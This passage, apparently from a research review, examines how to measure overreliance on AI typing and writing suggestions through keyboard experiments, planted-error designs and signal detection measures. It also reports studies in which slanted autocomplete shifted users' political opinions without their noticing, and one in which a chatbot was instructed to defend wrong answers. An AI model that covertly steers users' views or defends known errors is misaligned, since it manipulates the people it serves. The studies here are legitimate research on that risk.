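Accuracy here meant the largest share of keystrokes that suggestions could save in a phrase. For example, typing "calm" and a space takes five keystrokes, and suggestions could save three of them if the strip showed "calm" as soon as the participant had typed "ca". Suggestions were 10% accurate for twelve participants, 50% for another twelve and 90% for another twelve. By the same measure, the suggestions built into Apple's desktop system were 55% accurate when they offered one word and 69% when they offered three.

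| | Phone | Tablet | Desktop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words per minute without suggestions | 29.9 | 35.0 | 76.5 |
| Words per minute with suggestions | 30.8 | 32.6 | 68.2 |
| Suggestions used per phrase | 1.9 | 1.5 | 0.3 |
| Keystrokes saved | 26% | 22% | 5% |
| Keystrokes saved at 90% accuracy | 62% | 55% | 15% |

Participants used about six times as many suggestions on the phone as on the desktop. The same people used both devices, the suggestions were equally accurate, and participants' ratings of that accuracy did not differ detectably between devices. It is therefore unlikely that they used more suggestions on the phone because they thought those suggestions were better. They probably did so because typing long words with one thumb is slow. Accepting a suggestion may also have been easier on the phone, where participants tapped it, than on the desktop, where they had to press 1, 2 or 3.

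Typing speed without suggestions was a better predictor of how much people used suggestions than the type of device was. Roy and colleagues measured the relationship between typing speed and keystroke savings with Kendall's tau, which runs from −1 for opposite rankings to 1 for identical ones. At 50% accuracy, tau was −0.62. Ignoring ties, this means that in about 81% of pairs of measurements, the measurement with faster typing had smaller keystroke savings.

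Keystroke savings were far from proportional to accuracy. Participants saved 2% of keystrokes at 10% accuracy, roughly 7% at 50% and 44% at 90%. Between 50% and 90%, accuracy less than doubled, but savings rose about sixfold. On a phone, a large improvement in the keyboard's accuracy could therefore be mistaken for a sudden increase in users' trust.

Some of that rise may have involved trust. Participants with better suggestions rated them as more accurate, and in Lee and See's sequence such beliefs lead to trust and then to reliance. But this trust would have been justified. Acceptance varied from almost nothing to more than half of the text, yet no wrong suggestions remained in the finished phrases, because the software required an exact copy.

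### Suggestions that cost time

Suggestions often make people type more slowly, even though people seem to use them to avoid slow typing. Roy and colleagues compared each participant's speed with and without suggestions, and found that suggestions sped up only slow typists, and only when the suggestions were very accurate. The fastest typist in the experiment typed 79 words per minute slower with suggestions that were only 10% accurate.

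People may like suggestions even when suggestions slow them down. In *A Cost–Benefit Study of Text Entry Suggestion Interaction* (2016), participants copied text with suggestions that were always visible, never visible, or visible only when their estimated chance of being right was high enough. When suggestions appeared more readily, participants needed fewer keyboard actions and liked the interface more, but they were slower on average. Someone who prefers tapping fewer keys can reasonably accept a suggestion that slows her down by half a second, whether or not she trusts it.

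Kamvar and Baluja, in *Query Suggestions for Mobile Search*, found something similar in 2008 on phones with nine keys, where most letters take several presses. Thirty people entered 23 searches each, only five of them without suggestions. Those who saw suggestions pressed 18.7 keys per search on average, compared with 31.2 for those who didn't, but took about the same time (20.8 and 20.1 seconds). They also rated the work less demanding and more enjoyable.

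Participants accepted the right suggestion 88.5% of the time. They accepted it half the time even when scrolling to it and accepting it took more key presses than typing the rest of the search. Kamvar and Baluja think comparing the two was too complicated to do while typing, because a person would have to add up the presses for each remaining letter and compare the total with the suggestion's position in the list. The search also disappeared from the screen before participants typed it, so recognising it in a list may have been easier than recalling the rest.

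Alharbi and colleagues tried to measure how much time suggestions add to typing on modern phones. They recruited 170 people online and analysed data from 150, who copied 30 phrases each. Suggestions supplied about 3.4 characters per phrase, or 11% of the text. Participants paused for an average of 0.97 seconds before picking a suggested word. The words they picked took an average of 7.07 seconds to enter, compared with 4.98 seconds for all words.

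The researchers conclude that picking a word takes about two seconds longer than typing it, but this is probably an overestimate. The picked words averaged seven letters, compared with about four for all words in the phrases, so the picked words would have taken longer to type anyway. The times are also hard to reconcile with the participants' average speed of 33 words per minute, at which a five-character word takes less than two seconds. The pause of about a second is more believable and close to the estimate from ResearchIME's logs.

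Alharbi and colleagues also found that people typed phrases more slowly when they used suggestions in them. That comparison has a different problem, because slow typists may use more suggestions. If people who type 25 words per minute accepted suggestions for 30% of their words, and people who type 45 accepted them for 10%, the heavy users would be much slower even if suggestions had no effect on anyone's speed.

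*Typing Behavior is About More than Speed* (2023) analyzes 15,162 users of mobile devices and controls for how fast they naturally type, which separates two effects. Slower typists use suggestions more often, and using suggestions makes them slower still. Saving time therefore can't be the only reason they accept so many, unless they misjudge how long using suggestions takes.

### How much speed explains

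In the largest of these copying experiments, reported in *How do People Type on Mobile Devices* (Palin, Feit and colleagues, 2019), 37,370 visitors to a typing-test website each copied 15 English sentences using their own phone and keyboard. Those who used only suggestions typed more slowly on average (32.8 words per minute) than those who used no typing aids (34.8) or only autocorrect (43.4).

The correlation between typing speed and the share of words people entered with suggestions was −0.183, so a linear relationship with speed explains only about 3% of the variation in that share. Roy and colleagues found a much stronger relationship, but they compared typing on a phone with typing on a full-size keyboard. Among people who all use phones, speeds differ less and other causes matter more.

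Even the 3% is uncertain. Palin and colleagues measured speed while people were using whatever aids they had, so the figure combines the effect of speed on suggestion use with the reverse effect. They also inferred accepted suggestions from changes in the text field. In a test with 15 volunteers, only 71 of the 102 events their software labelled as accepted suggestions were correctly labelled. Such mistakes usually weaken a correlation. The participants were also mostly young, and only 19% of those who started the test finished both it and the questionnaire.

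Autocorrect users typed faster, which could mean that autocorrect lets people type quickly without stopping to fix slips, or that confident, fast typists leave it switched on. Alharbi and colleagues found no significant difference in speed between phrases with and without autocorrections. Wrong autocorrections took an average of 5.5 seconds to fix, but only 7% of autocorrections were wrong.

Participants left 36% of these wrong autocorrections in the text, even though the correct phrase was on the screen for them to compare. Alharbi and colleagues could not tell whether participants had missed the errors or had noticed them and not bothered to fix them. An experimenter who knows which words are wrong can therefore count the errors left in the text, but needs another way to tell which ones participants noticed.

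### Accepting a word in order to change it

*Typing Behavior is About More than Speed* identifies eight strategies for using suggestions, including completion, correction and next-word prediction. In completion, a writer types "congrat" and taps "congratulations". In correction, she types "tommorow" and taps "tomorrow". In next-word prediction, she taps "late" after "Running" without typing any letters of "late".

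Writers rely on the keyboard to different degrees in these taps. In the first case, the writer knows the word and mainly wants to avoid typing it. In the second, she may not know how to spell the word, so she has to trust the keyboard's spelling. In the third, she may have already had "late" in mind or got the idea from the strip. The study finds that the strategy, along with characteristics of the word such as its length and frequency, helps predict whether someone will select a suggestion. Two people who trust their keyboards equally could have different acceptance shares just because one writes longer words.

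People can also accept a suggestion they already know is wrong, like the person who accepted "selected" and deleted the ending to get "select". Because they planned the deletion, it doesn't show that they regretted accepting the suggestion or noticed an error on rereading.

Whether this saves effort depends on how much of the word matches. Say a writer has typed *k* letters, the suggestion has *s* letters, and the first *m* of them match the word she wants. The keyboard adds a space after the suggestion, which she has to delete and type again after changing the ending. Counting the tap, she saves

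2*m* − *s* − *k* − 2 keystrokes

compared with finishing the word by hand. If she wants "appointment" and accepts "appointments" after typing "app", this is 22 − 12 − 3 − 2, a saving of five. For "long" after she has typed the "l" of "longer", it is 8 − 4 − 1 − 2, a saving of one.

Planned changes like these can produce quite different deletion rates in a log. With "appointments", she deletes one of the nine letters she accepted, so the later deletion rate is 11%. With "long", she deletes only the space, so the rate is zero if the log counts only letters. In both cases she read the suggestion closely enough to know how to fix it. A test that counts every accepted wrong word as overreliance would include both, even though rejecting the suggestions would only have given her more to type.

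Alharbi and colleagues recorded how often people went back to a suggestion they had picked. Participants picked 2,956 suggested words and later changed or added to 48 of them, or 1.6%. They adjusted the ending of a word close to the one they wanted in only four cases, which took 0.69 seconds on average, compared with 8.03 seconds for all 48 edits. This speed is consistent with having planned the change before picking the word, though four cases are too few to establish a typical time.

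The 1.6% is the closest figure in these studies to the later deletion rate missing from everyday phone logs, and under the proposed measure such a low rate would be a warning sign of overreliance. But the word participants needed appeared in the strip 94% of the time, and they could check it against the phrase on the screen, which can explain most of the low rate. The share of picked words that were wrong and left uncorrected would show whether participants relied too much on suggestions, but Alharbi and colleagues report errors only for typed and picked words together.

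People may more often pick a similar word, planning to edit it, in everyday typing, where the suggestion strip often lacks the right word. Li and Feit's simulated typist did this in about 3% of its suggestion use, compared with roughly 0.1% of picks in the experiment. Roy and colleagues' software made this strategy nearly useless by hiding any suggestion, other than the target word, that could have saved keystrokes.

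An analyst could flag quick edits to the end of a word as likely planned changes and report the later deletion rate with and without them.

### Spelling, second languages and disability

Accepting many suggestions can also be sensible for people who have trouble with spelling or with the language they're writing in. *The Impact of Multiple Parallel Phrase Suggestions on Email Input* (Buschek, Zürn and Eiband, 2021) compared native and non-native speakers writing emails in English. Offering several phrases at once helped people come up with ideas but made them less efficient. Non-native speakers benefited more from the extra suggestions.

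Speed is probably part of the reason non-native speakers find suggestions useful. In Palin and colleagues' data, native English speakers typed 37.8 words per minute, while people who don't normally type in English typed 25.6. But a second-language writer can also benefit from suggestions that slow her down, if they give her a spelling or phrase she didn't know.

Two writers who accept the same suggestions can differ in whether the keyboard helps them. If each accepts its spelling of 100 difficult words and 95 are right, a writer who would have spelled 85 correctly alone gains ten correct words, while one who would have spelled 99 correctly loses four. The first writer still faces a risk that these totals don't show, because someone who doesn't know a spelling is less able to notice when the keyboard gets it wrong. Accepting every suggestion may be good reliance for her, even though careful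 checking may be nearly impossible.

Engineers originally developed word suggestions for people with disabilities. When each letter takes great effort, saving keystrokes can be worthwhile even if typing takes longer. Roy and colleagues cite a 1996 study in which suggestions slowed down people with spinal cord injuries who typed with a stick held in the mouth, though prediction has improved greatly since then. They also cite an experiment on an on-screen keyboard in which people used 93.6% of the keystroke savings available from an advanced prediction system, but only 78.2% of those from a basic one. In an ordinary phone log, such heavy use would look like overreliance.

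Extra suggestions do not always help, even on a slow keyboard. Adhikary, Isom and Vertanen (2022), in *The Impact of Number of Predictions on User Performance*, had able-bodied people select each key by staying on it for one second. Offering them more predictions did not increase their typing speed. The time spent reading a longer list may have offset the time saved on keystrokes.

Disability can also lead people to avoid suggestions. Alnfiai and Kabir (2024), in *Exploring the impact of word prediction assistive features on smartphone keyboards*, studied 11 blind people who used iPhones with VoiceOver, Apple's screen reader. Most had turned predictions off or didn't use them. Several said that choosing a wrong word was a serious nuisance because they had to find the delete key and press it twice for every letter. They accepted few suggestions partly because of the effort of undoing a mistake,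 which could deter even someone who thinks the keyboard is usually right.

In the same study, participants corrected more errors with predictions than without (7.4% against 5.8%) and left fewer in the text (2.4% against 3.2%). Alnfiai and Kabir suggest that people noticed wrong suggestions because VoiceOver read the whole word aloud, but often missed doubled letters or deleted spaces in their own typing. A blind writer's high rate of later deletion may therefore reflect how the phone presents the word. The experiment is weaker evidence about everyday habits, because the researchers told participants to check the suggestions after every letter.

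### Copying and composing

Copying tasks let researchers count errors, but they remove some of the main reasons to rely on a keyboard's suggestions. Someone who can see "restaurant" in the sentence she is copying doesn't need a suggestion to spell it. The experiments by Roy, Alharbi, Palin and their colleagues therefore probably underestimate how much spelling difficulty leads people to accept suggestions in ordinary writing.

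Copying tasks also remove the errors that make overreliance most serious. Like Li and Feit's simulated typist, participants always have a target word, so a plausible but wrong suggestion, such as an incorrect time, is unlikely to mislead them. These tasks can show that acceptance varies even when trust plays little part, but not how much trust matters when a writer is unsure and has something to lose.

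Suggestions may also affect speed differently when people compose text rather than copy it. Arnold, Chauncey and Gajos (2020) asked people to write captions for images and found that suggestions made them faster, although fast typists gained less. One likely reason for the difference is that someone writing a caption can accept any suitable word, while someone copying has to wait for a particular word to appear. This flexibility makes acceptance harder to interpret, because suggestions also changed what people wrote. A writer can save time by accepting a word that suits the image, even if they would have chosen a different word on their own.

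Composing a message involves uncertainty about wording and spelling that copying removes, but the experimenter doesn't know what text the writer intended. One compromise would be to give people facts, such as a meeting place and time, and ask them to write a message in their own words. The researcher could still count a wrong time as an error, while the writer would choose the wording and have to spell it herself.

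### Comparing people fairly

A researcher who wants to use acceptance to compare two people's trust has to hold the other causes constant:

| Possible cause of a difference | How to hold it constant |
|---|---|
| Typing speed | Measure it with suggestions off and compare people with similar speeds |
| Device and grip | Compare the same kind of device, with the same number of fingers |
| Autocorrect | Use the same setting for everyone |
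| Suggestion accuracy | Measure how early the right word appears for each person's own text |
| Display of suggestions | Use the same number of words, position and way of accepting them |
| Choice of words | Compare words of similar length and frequency |
| Language and spelling | Test spelling without help, and compare people with similar results |
| Effort of deleting | Compare people who use the same editing tools and screen reader settings |
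| Purpose of the text | Compare the same kind of message, with similar consequences for a mistake |

Matching people on all of these would require a very large sample, which is another reason to follow one person over time instead.

Any remaining difference may not reflect trust, because some people enjoy tapping suggestions more than others do. To estimate trust's contribution, a study would have to measure trust separately, for example with a questionnaire, and test whether it improves the prediction of acceptance. If the variables in the table explained 50% of the variation between people and adding trust raised this to 55%, trust's contribution would be the extra five percentage points. None of these typing experiments made that comparison. Roy and colleagues came closest by asking people how accurate the suggestions were, and the answers hardly differed between devices even though use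 differed sixfold.

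## Experiments with wrong or slanted suggestions

Typing experiments can explain why people accept suggestions, but measuring overreliance also requires knowing which suggestions they should have rejected. Studies of AI advice usually do this by asking questions with known answers. In studies of writing, researchers can insert errors into the suggestions, or slant them towards one side of an argument, and see how far people follow them.

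### Counting right and wrong advice separately

Participants in these experiments usually answer before they see the AI's advice, so researchers can measure how often the advice changes their minds. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, for example, participants judged whether an array of 12 faces looked more sad or more happy, then saw the judgement of a biased AI. They changed their answer in 32.7% of trials when the AI's answer differed from theirs, but in only 0.3% when it was the same, so the researchers could attribute nearly every change to the AI. Keyboard logs can't be used this way because they don't record what users intended to type before they saw a suggestion.

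*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) counted right and wrong advice separately, because changing an answer is a mistake only if the first answer was right. The paper reanalysed 10 datasets containing 41,809 choices by 1,229 people, who had judged, for example, whether a skin lesion was cancerous, a video was a deepfake or a hotel review was genuine. The AI was right 77% of the time. When it contradicted a person's answer, people adopted the AI's answer in 34% of the cases where it was right and kept their own in 80% of the cases where it was wrong.

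In 1,000 cases, that comes to roughly this:

| | AI right, person wrong | AI wrong, person right |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreements | 210 | 130 |
| Person switched to the AI's answer | 71 | 26 |
| Person kept her own answer | 139 | 104 |

People switched in 97 of the 340 disagreements, or 29%. That figure combines 71 cases in which the advice helped with 26 cases of overreliance, and it gives no hint of the 139 cases of underreliance. Ignoring good advice was more than five times as common as accepting bad advice. (The numbers are partly estimates, since the same people judged the same cases with and without advice in only five of the datasets.)

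Berger and colleagues call the share of right advice that people follow the hit rate and the share of wrong advice they follow the false alarm rate. These terms come from signal detection theory, which turns the two rates into two other quantities:

*d′* = *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false alarm rate)

*c* = −½ × [*z*(hit rate) + *z*(false alarm rate)]

The function *z* converts a proportion into a position on the bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. The quantity *d′* measures how well a person tells right advice from wrong, and is zero if she accepts both equally often, while *c* measures her general tendency to reject advice. The pooled rates of 34% and 20% give a *d′* of about 0.43 and a *c* of about 0.63. Someone who followed 90% of right advice and 10% of wrong advice would have a *d′* of 2.56 and a *c* of zero. People in these datasets were therefore poor at telling good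 advice from bad and also reluctant to take advice.

The separation is attractive for keyboards because many causes that raise or lower acceptance, such as typing speed and grip, should affect right and wrong suggestions alike. But *d′* doesn't remove their effect completely. Suppose the person with rates of 90% and 10% starts ignoring half of all suggestions at random. Her rates fall to 45% and 5%, and her *d′* falls from 2.56 to 1.52, although she judges the suggestions she reads as well as before. The ratio of the two rates stays at nine to one, so it is a better measure for people who overlook many suggestions.

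The low hit rate in these experiments may also not apply to phones. Berger and colleagues compared the usual procedure with one in which a second person, who hadn't seen the AI's answer, settled each disagreement. When the AI was right, the second person agreed with it 71% of the time, about twice as often as people who had already given a different answer. People probably resist good advice partly because they have committed to an answer. A writer who sees "station" before she has decided what to call the place has no earlier answer to defend, so she may accept more suggestions, both right and wrong.

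### Errors planted in longer text

Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, planted errors in the output of a chatbot based on GPT-4. A browser extension recorded the clicks, keystrokes, pastes and deletions of 77 participants during three tasks:

- In a quiz, participants ranked 15 items by their usefulness for survival on the moon or in a desert. The chatbot gave a wrong ranking and defended it. The researchers compared each participant's score with and without the chatbot.
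- In a summary of a 700-word scientific article, the chatbot's version contained 11 altered details. One of them changed the purpose of sneezing from flushing out particulates to flushing out cells.
- In a plan for a trip to Copenhagen, the chatbot could give any of 20 false details, such as wrong admission prices.

For the summary and trip tasks, the overreliance score was the share of planted errors that remained in the participant's final text. This score is close to the leftover error in the probability model, a quantity that a keyboard log does not contain.

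In the trip task, participants in the high-overreliance groups pasted text five or six times in a minute, often whole paragraphs, and edited little. Those in the low-overreliance groups pasted one to three times and sometimes typed or deleted text afterwards. The high-overreliance pattern resembles the proposed measure's warning sign, a high acceptance share with a low later deletion rate, and is some of the best support for reading that sign as overreliance.

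However, part of the connection comes from how the score is calculated. A participant who asked the chatbot only about museums might never have seen the false details about restaurants, and so couldn't have kept them. Someone who pasted five paragraphs would have brought in more planted errors than someone who pasted one, even if both checked equally carefully. A fairer score would divide the number of errors each person kept by the number she saw.

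Liu and colleagues found the patterns by searching the logs for groups of similar actions, then kept the groups whose scores were replicated in separate test data. Each stretch of activity in a group lasted 10 to 60 seconds but received the participant's score for the whole task. Frequent pasting during one minute can therefore indicate that a participant kept many errors in the task, but not that she accepted them during that minute.

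Some participants with high scores had doubts. In the quiz, they paused for a long time, asked the chatbot further questions, and then adopted its answer. They were checking the answer with a chatbot that had been instructed to defend its errors. In the probability model, a check always finds the error, but these checks may have made people more confident in a wrong ranking.

### A planted-error test on a keyboard

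A keyboard version could ask people to compose messages from given facts. A card might state that the writer is meeting Sam at the station at six and bringing a blue folder. When the writer reaches the time, the keyboard offers "six" in some messages and "seven" in others. The wrong word has to be as plausible as the right one and appear in the same position, and the researcher has to decide whether to show the right word elsewhere in the suggestion bar when the wrong one is offered. Some participants should write without suggestions, since people also misremember times on their own.

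Suppose 100 people write 40 messages each, and one message in ten contains a planted error. The researcher compares the 400 planted errors with 400 right suggestions at similar points in other messages:

| | Right suggestions | Planted errors |
|---|---|---|
| Shown | 400 | 400 |
| Accepted | 240 (60%) | 80 (20%) |
| Later deleted | 6 (2.5% of accepted) | 20 (25% of accepted) |
| Left in the message | 234 | 60 |

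The participants rejected most wrong suggestions, later deleted a quarter of those they accepted, and sent 15% of all the wrong suggestions they saw. They also deleted 2.5% of the right suggestions they accepted, which gives a baseline for changes of mind and slips of the thumb. An ordinary log would not separate right suggestions from wrong ones, so it would show only the combined deletion rate of 8.1% (26 of 320 accepted suggestions).

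In everyday typing, checking would affect the combined rate even less, because a smaller share of suggestions at such points would probably be wrong. If 2% of 10,000 suggestions were wrong and people behaved as in the table, they would accept 5,920 suggestions and delete 157 of them, a later deletion rate of 2.7%. If they then stopped rereading but still deleted right suggestions as before, the rate would fall only to 2.5%, while the number of errors sent would rise from 30 to 40.

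Planted errors also have to be rare enough that participants don't learn to distrust the strip, as they soon would if half the suggestions were wrong. But one planted error in 40 messages would provide too little evidence about each person's habits, though the average for a large group could still be precise. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest using planted errors to plot how often people rely on a system against how often it is correct. For a keyboard, that would require several groups with different error rates, and therefore even more participants.

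Planting errors in real private messages would be more realistic, but it could harm people outside the study. If a writer means to suggest meeting at "six" and accepts "seven" without noticing, the recipient may arrive an hour late and miss a train. The recipient hasn't consented to that risk, even if the writer agreed to see some wrong suggestions. A wrong dose or address could do much greater damage. To know that "seven" was wrong, the researchers would also have to read the message or ask the writer what she meant, which gives up the privacy that other keyboard studies are designed to protect.

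When the writer presses Send, the phone could hold the message, reveal the planted word and let her correct it. This would protect the recipient, but the writer would then know that the keyboard plants wrong words and would check more carefully from then on. A better compromise is to have participants write messages with invented facts to invented recipients. No one would miss a meeting because of a planted error, though participants might check less than they do in important real messages because they would have less to lose.

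### Suggestions that change opinions

A planted "seven" is either in the message or not, but a suggestion can also influence someone partway. Ibrahim and colleagues describe a measure of this for numerical estimates, called the weight of advice. In its usual form, it is

weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer)

Suppose a writer thinks her journey will take 20 minutes, sees the suggestion "30 minutes", and types "25 minutes" herself. She moved 5 of the 10 minutes towards the suggestion, so the weight of advice is 50%, but her acceptance share is zero.

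Slanted suggestions can also shift opinions. Waldron (2023), in *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions*, describes an experiment in which more than 1,500 people wrote a paragraph on whether social media is good for society. Some participants had an AI assistant that favoured one answer, and they argued for that answer twice as often as people who wrote without AI. They were also more likely to say afterwards that they held the same opinion.

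In a Cornell-led study published in *Science Advances* in March 2026, Sterling Williams-Ceci, Mor Naaman and colleagues tested whether such a shift happens on political questions. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) reports that 1,485 participants in the first of two experiments wrote short essays about standardised testing in schools. Some saw grey phrases of about 24 words that favoured testing and could accept them with the Tab key. Others wrote without AI, and a third group read a fixed list of the AI's arguments before writing.

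On a five-point scale, the autocomplete group ended up nearly half a point closer to the AI's position than people who wrote without AI. Autocomplete also shifted people's views more than the list of arguments did, so reading the arguments can't easily explain the whole shift, though people may have read the list less attentively than phrases that appeared as they wrote.

About 30% of the autocomplete group accepted no suggested words. Dolan reports that their views shifted too, which would mean that people with an acceptance share of zero had changed their minds. The size of their shift is less clear. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* reports a shift of almost half a point for everyone who saw the suggestions, including those who accepted none. A half-point shift could be an average of zero for the 30% and about 0.7 points for the rest.

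It is also difficult to compare participants who accepted nothing with people who had no AI. The experimenters assigned people to groups at random, but participants chose whether to accept any text. Someone who already supported testing and had plenty of her own arguments might have ignored the suggestions and still ended up close to the AI's position.

The second experiment dealt with part of this problem by asking 1,097 people for their opinions weeks before they wrote. Each then wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for people with felony convictions, genetically modified organisms or fracking. The AI, now based on GPT-4, favoured the liberal or the conservative side depending on the topic. People who saw its suggestions shifted from their earlier opinions towards the side it favoured, while people who wrote without AI didn't.

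Most participants were unaware of the influence. Roughly three-quarters of those who wrote with the AI called its suggestions "reasonable and balanced", according to Science News. "We told people before, and after, to be careful," Naaman said in Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write*, but their attitudes still shifted. The failure of these warnings also complicates the ethics of such experiments, since researchers usually rely on a debriefing to undo any deception.

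The change of opinion is a more basic problem for the later deletion rate than any error in the log. Suppose a writer is undecided about the death penalty, accepts a suggested sentence against it, and agrees with that sentence by the end of her essay. She could then reread every word and still delete nothing. Her low deletion rate would result from the suggestion's influence and would not show whether she had checked the text.

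Keeping the sentence might even help change her mind. Williams-Ceci told Dolan that the experiments couldn't identify the cause, but mentioned three possibilities. People may adjust their attitude to match what they have written, infer their attitude from it, or think of the AI's arguments more easily. A writer who deletes a sentence promptly might escape some of its effect under the first two explanations, but under the third the argument stays in her memory either way.

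The study measured opinions only shortly after writing, so it doesn't show that the change lasted. The suggestions were also long and deliberately one-sided. A one-word suggestion on a phone offers much less opportunity to change someone's political views than a complete argument does.

### Ideas from rejected suggestions

*Reactive Writers* (Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues, 2026) reexamined the logs of the 2023 experiment on social media to see how the AI's ideas had entered people's paragraphs. The researchers analyzed 1,291 writing sessions, 462 of them without AI. The assistant, based on GPT-3, offered a phrase when the writer stopped typing for about two seconds. The researchers sorted the suggestions and the participants' own text into 20 topics, such as mental health or contact with friends and family.

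For each suggestion a participant saw on a topic, her text contained about 4.4 more words on that topic. She had typed about 1.95 of those words (44%) herself, so an acceptance log would miss almost half of the extra text associated with the suggestions.

Seeing at least one suggestion on a topic multiplied participants' odds of mentioning that topic anywhere in their text by 3.97, and their odds of writing about it in their own words by 1.65. If 20% of people would otherwise mention a topic, seeing a suggestion on it would raise that share to about 50%, or to about 29% counting only mentions in their own words.

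Some of this association arises because the AI based its suggestions on what the participant had already written. Someone who had begun a sentence about loneliness would get suggestions about loneliness. Bhat and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis isn't strictly causal. The comparison between assistants is more convincing because the experiment assigned the assistants at random. People with the critical assistant wrote more about addiction and bullying, and people with the positive one wrote more about global connections.

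Interviews with 19 people who did a similar task suggest how a rejected suggestion can still influence what someone writes. While watching a replay of their writing, several said they had taken an idea from a suggestion and put it in their own words. One said they wouldn't have thought of misinformation or hate speech by themselves. Two others disliked the AI's position so much that they wrote against it. Measured by acceptance, these two would count as independent of the AI, although the subject of their argument came from its suggestions.

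The logs also suggest that people may check suggestions even if they delete few of them. Participants with AI took on average about 31% of their text from suggestions, but saved only 7.5% in time. Suggestions were on their screens for about 110 seconds per session. When the researchers simulated the same suggestions for people who wrote without AI, those writers' pauses would have accounted for only 72 seconds. Bhat and colleagues conclude that participants spent at least 37 seconds evaluating suggestions, most of which must have come before they accepted or rejected them.

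At least one participant stopped checking as trust grew, reading the first few suggestions completely but then "hitting tab when the suggestion appeared without reading the entire sentence". The proposed measure assumes this sequence, in which good experiences lead to trust and trust leads to less checking. But the evidence for it comes from an interview. The log would record acceptances before and after the change, but not when the participant stopped reading suggestions to the end.

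Another participant felt free to accept text because "I can always change it". People may value being able to delete a suggestion even if they never do. One participant who did make a change removed "overall" from a suggested sentence saying that, overall, social media was good for society. Deleting that word made the claim more cautious, a change in meaning that a character count would understate. The AI's framing remained and would still count as retained.

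### Words that never appear

Suggestions can also lead people to leave things out. Arnold, Chauncey and Gajos (2020), in *Predictive Text Encourages Predictable Writing*, studied this with ordinary single-word suggestions on a phone keyboard. Each of 109 people wrote captions for 12 images, four with suggestions always visible, four with none, and four with suggestions only when the model was confident. The predictions didn't take the image into account.

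The researchers needed a measure that worked even when suggestions were off, so they ran the predictive model on every finished caption. They called a word "predictable" if it would have been among the three suggestions before the writer typed its first letter. This measure describes the text itself, regardless of how the writer entered it.

| | Always visible | Only when confident | Never visible |
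|---|---|---|---|
| Words per caption | 13.9 | 13.4 | 14.6 |
| Unpredictable words | 5.6 | 5.8 | 6.7 |
| Predictable share | 61% | 57% | 55% |

Captions contained about one fewer unpredictable word when suggestions were always visible. Writers may have replaced their own words with suggested ones, as when someone about to write "hitter" sees "man" and takes it instead. That could leave the caption's length unchanged. Suggestions may also have led writers to skip words. For example, if a writer is about to type "on a green tennis court" and the strip offers "tennis" after "a", she may accept it and leave out "green".

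Arnold and colleagues looked for places where such a skip could have happened in 436 captions that people wrote without suggestions. In 69% of the captions, the model would have offered the word after next at least once. This shows only that opportunities to skip a word were common. Nobody recorded the writers' intentions, and the researchers thought of this explanation after seeing the data.

In the tennis example, the log shows that the writer accepted "tennis" and never deleted it. Both measures would count this as a success, because "green" never entered the text. If she had typed "green" and later deleted it, that deletion still wouldn't count towards the later deletion rate, which covers only accepted text. No rule for tagging characters can recover a word the writer considered but never entered.

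The effect was small, and a shorter caption isn't necessarily worse. Participants also left fewer typing errors when they had suggestions. Of the 124 captions with errors, 73 came from the one-third of the experiment that had no suggestions. But the instructions asked for specific captions, so leaving out "green" made a caption worse for this task. Leaving out a word might matter more in a text saying where to meet, such as "north" in "north entrance".

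### Overlap without acceptance

Suggestions may influence words the writer types herself, so one alternative to an acceptance log is to compare the finished text with the suggestion. Welzel and Vincent (2026) did this in *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* with 47 people who read O. Henry's short story "After Twenty Years" and completed two writing tasks about it. Each participant saw an AI suggestion beside the editor for one task and wrote the other without AI. The suggestion was a full answer for the analytical task and a list of points for the creative one.

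People who write about the same story will use some of the same words whether or not they have seen the suggestion. Welzel and Vincent therefore also compared the texts that participants wrote without AI with the suggestion for that task, which those participants hadn't seen:

| Similarity to the suggestion | Had seen it | Had not seen it |
|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 0.108 | 0.093 |
| Structure | 0.042 | 0.025 |
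| Meaning | 0.676 | 0.642 |
| Sentiment | 0.092 | 0.040 |

The vocabulary score is the number of distinct words that appear in both texts, divided by the number that appear in either. Participants who hadn't seen the suggestion scored 86% as high as those who had. Without this comparison, most of the shared vocabulary could have been mistaken for the AI's influence. The difference in meaning was small enough to be due to chance. The researchers treat all four tests as exploratory.

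Even with a good baseline, overlap can be high when the most important word differs. "See you at six" and "see you at seven" share three of their five different words, for a score of 0.6. If the keyboard suggested the second and the writer sent the first, the high score would hide her correction of its error. The baseline also gives only the average effect of showing people a suggestion, so it can't identify which words a particular writer would have chosen anyway.

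The participants' accounts fit the idea that suggestions often influence more than wording. They said they had used the suggestion in 37 of the 47 tasks with AI. Of those 37 answers, 22 mentioned help with direction and 10 mentioned wording or paraphrasing. A count of accepted characters doesn't include help with direction, which can be important.

### Is influence overreliance?

Being influenced by a suggestion isn't necessarily a mistake, since it may remind a writer of an argument she finds convincing and would have been sorry to leave out. Welzel and Vincent call what they measured "adoption" and reserve "overreliance" for cases where adoption does harm. They see reason for concern when the writer doesn't realise how much the AI has shaped her text, when the task is supposed to exercise her own reasoning, or when the result misrepresents what she thinks. Since they had checked their suggestions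 for accuracy, their experiment couldn't show whether people accept wrong ones.

The Cornell study has a similar limitation as evidence of overreliance, because there is no answer key for whether the death penalty should be legal. An AI can persuade people for good reasons, so a shift towards its position isn't necessarily overreliance. But the whole shift doesn't seem to be ordinary persuasion, because autocomplete moved people more than a list of the AI's arguments did, and most of them thought the slanted suggestions were balanced. Writers who don't know that the AI has selected arguments from one side have no reason to look for the missing ones.

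Influence and overreliance can each occur without the other. A woman who means "six" but accepts "seven" has overrelied on the suggestion, even though she still believes the meeting is at six and would correct the word if she noticed it. Another writer might reject a suggested sentence but think about its argument and make the same point in her own words. The suggestion has influenced her, possibly for the better. Her acceptance share understates that influence, but it doesn't necessarily understate her overreliance.

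Ibrahim and colleagues propose judging how well people rely on AI in open-ended tasks by the outcomes, if necessary days or weeks later. In their terms, a person overrelies if she uses the AI and doesn't achieve what she wanted. For a message about a meeting, researchers could check whether both people arrive at the right time. For an essay, they could record the writer's opinion beforehand, wait a few weeks, show her both sides of the argument, and ask which sentences she still stands by. Sentences she originally kept but now rejects would be better evidence of unwanted influence than sentences she deleted while writing.

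## Acceptance and retention in coding assistants

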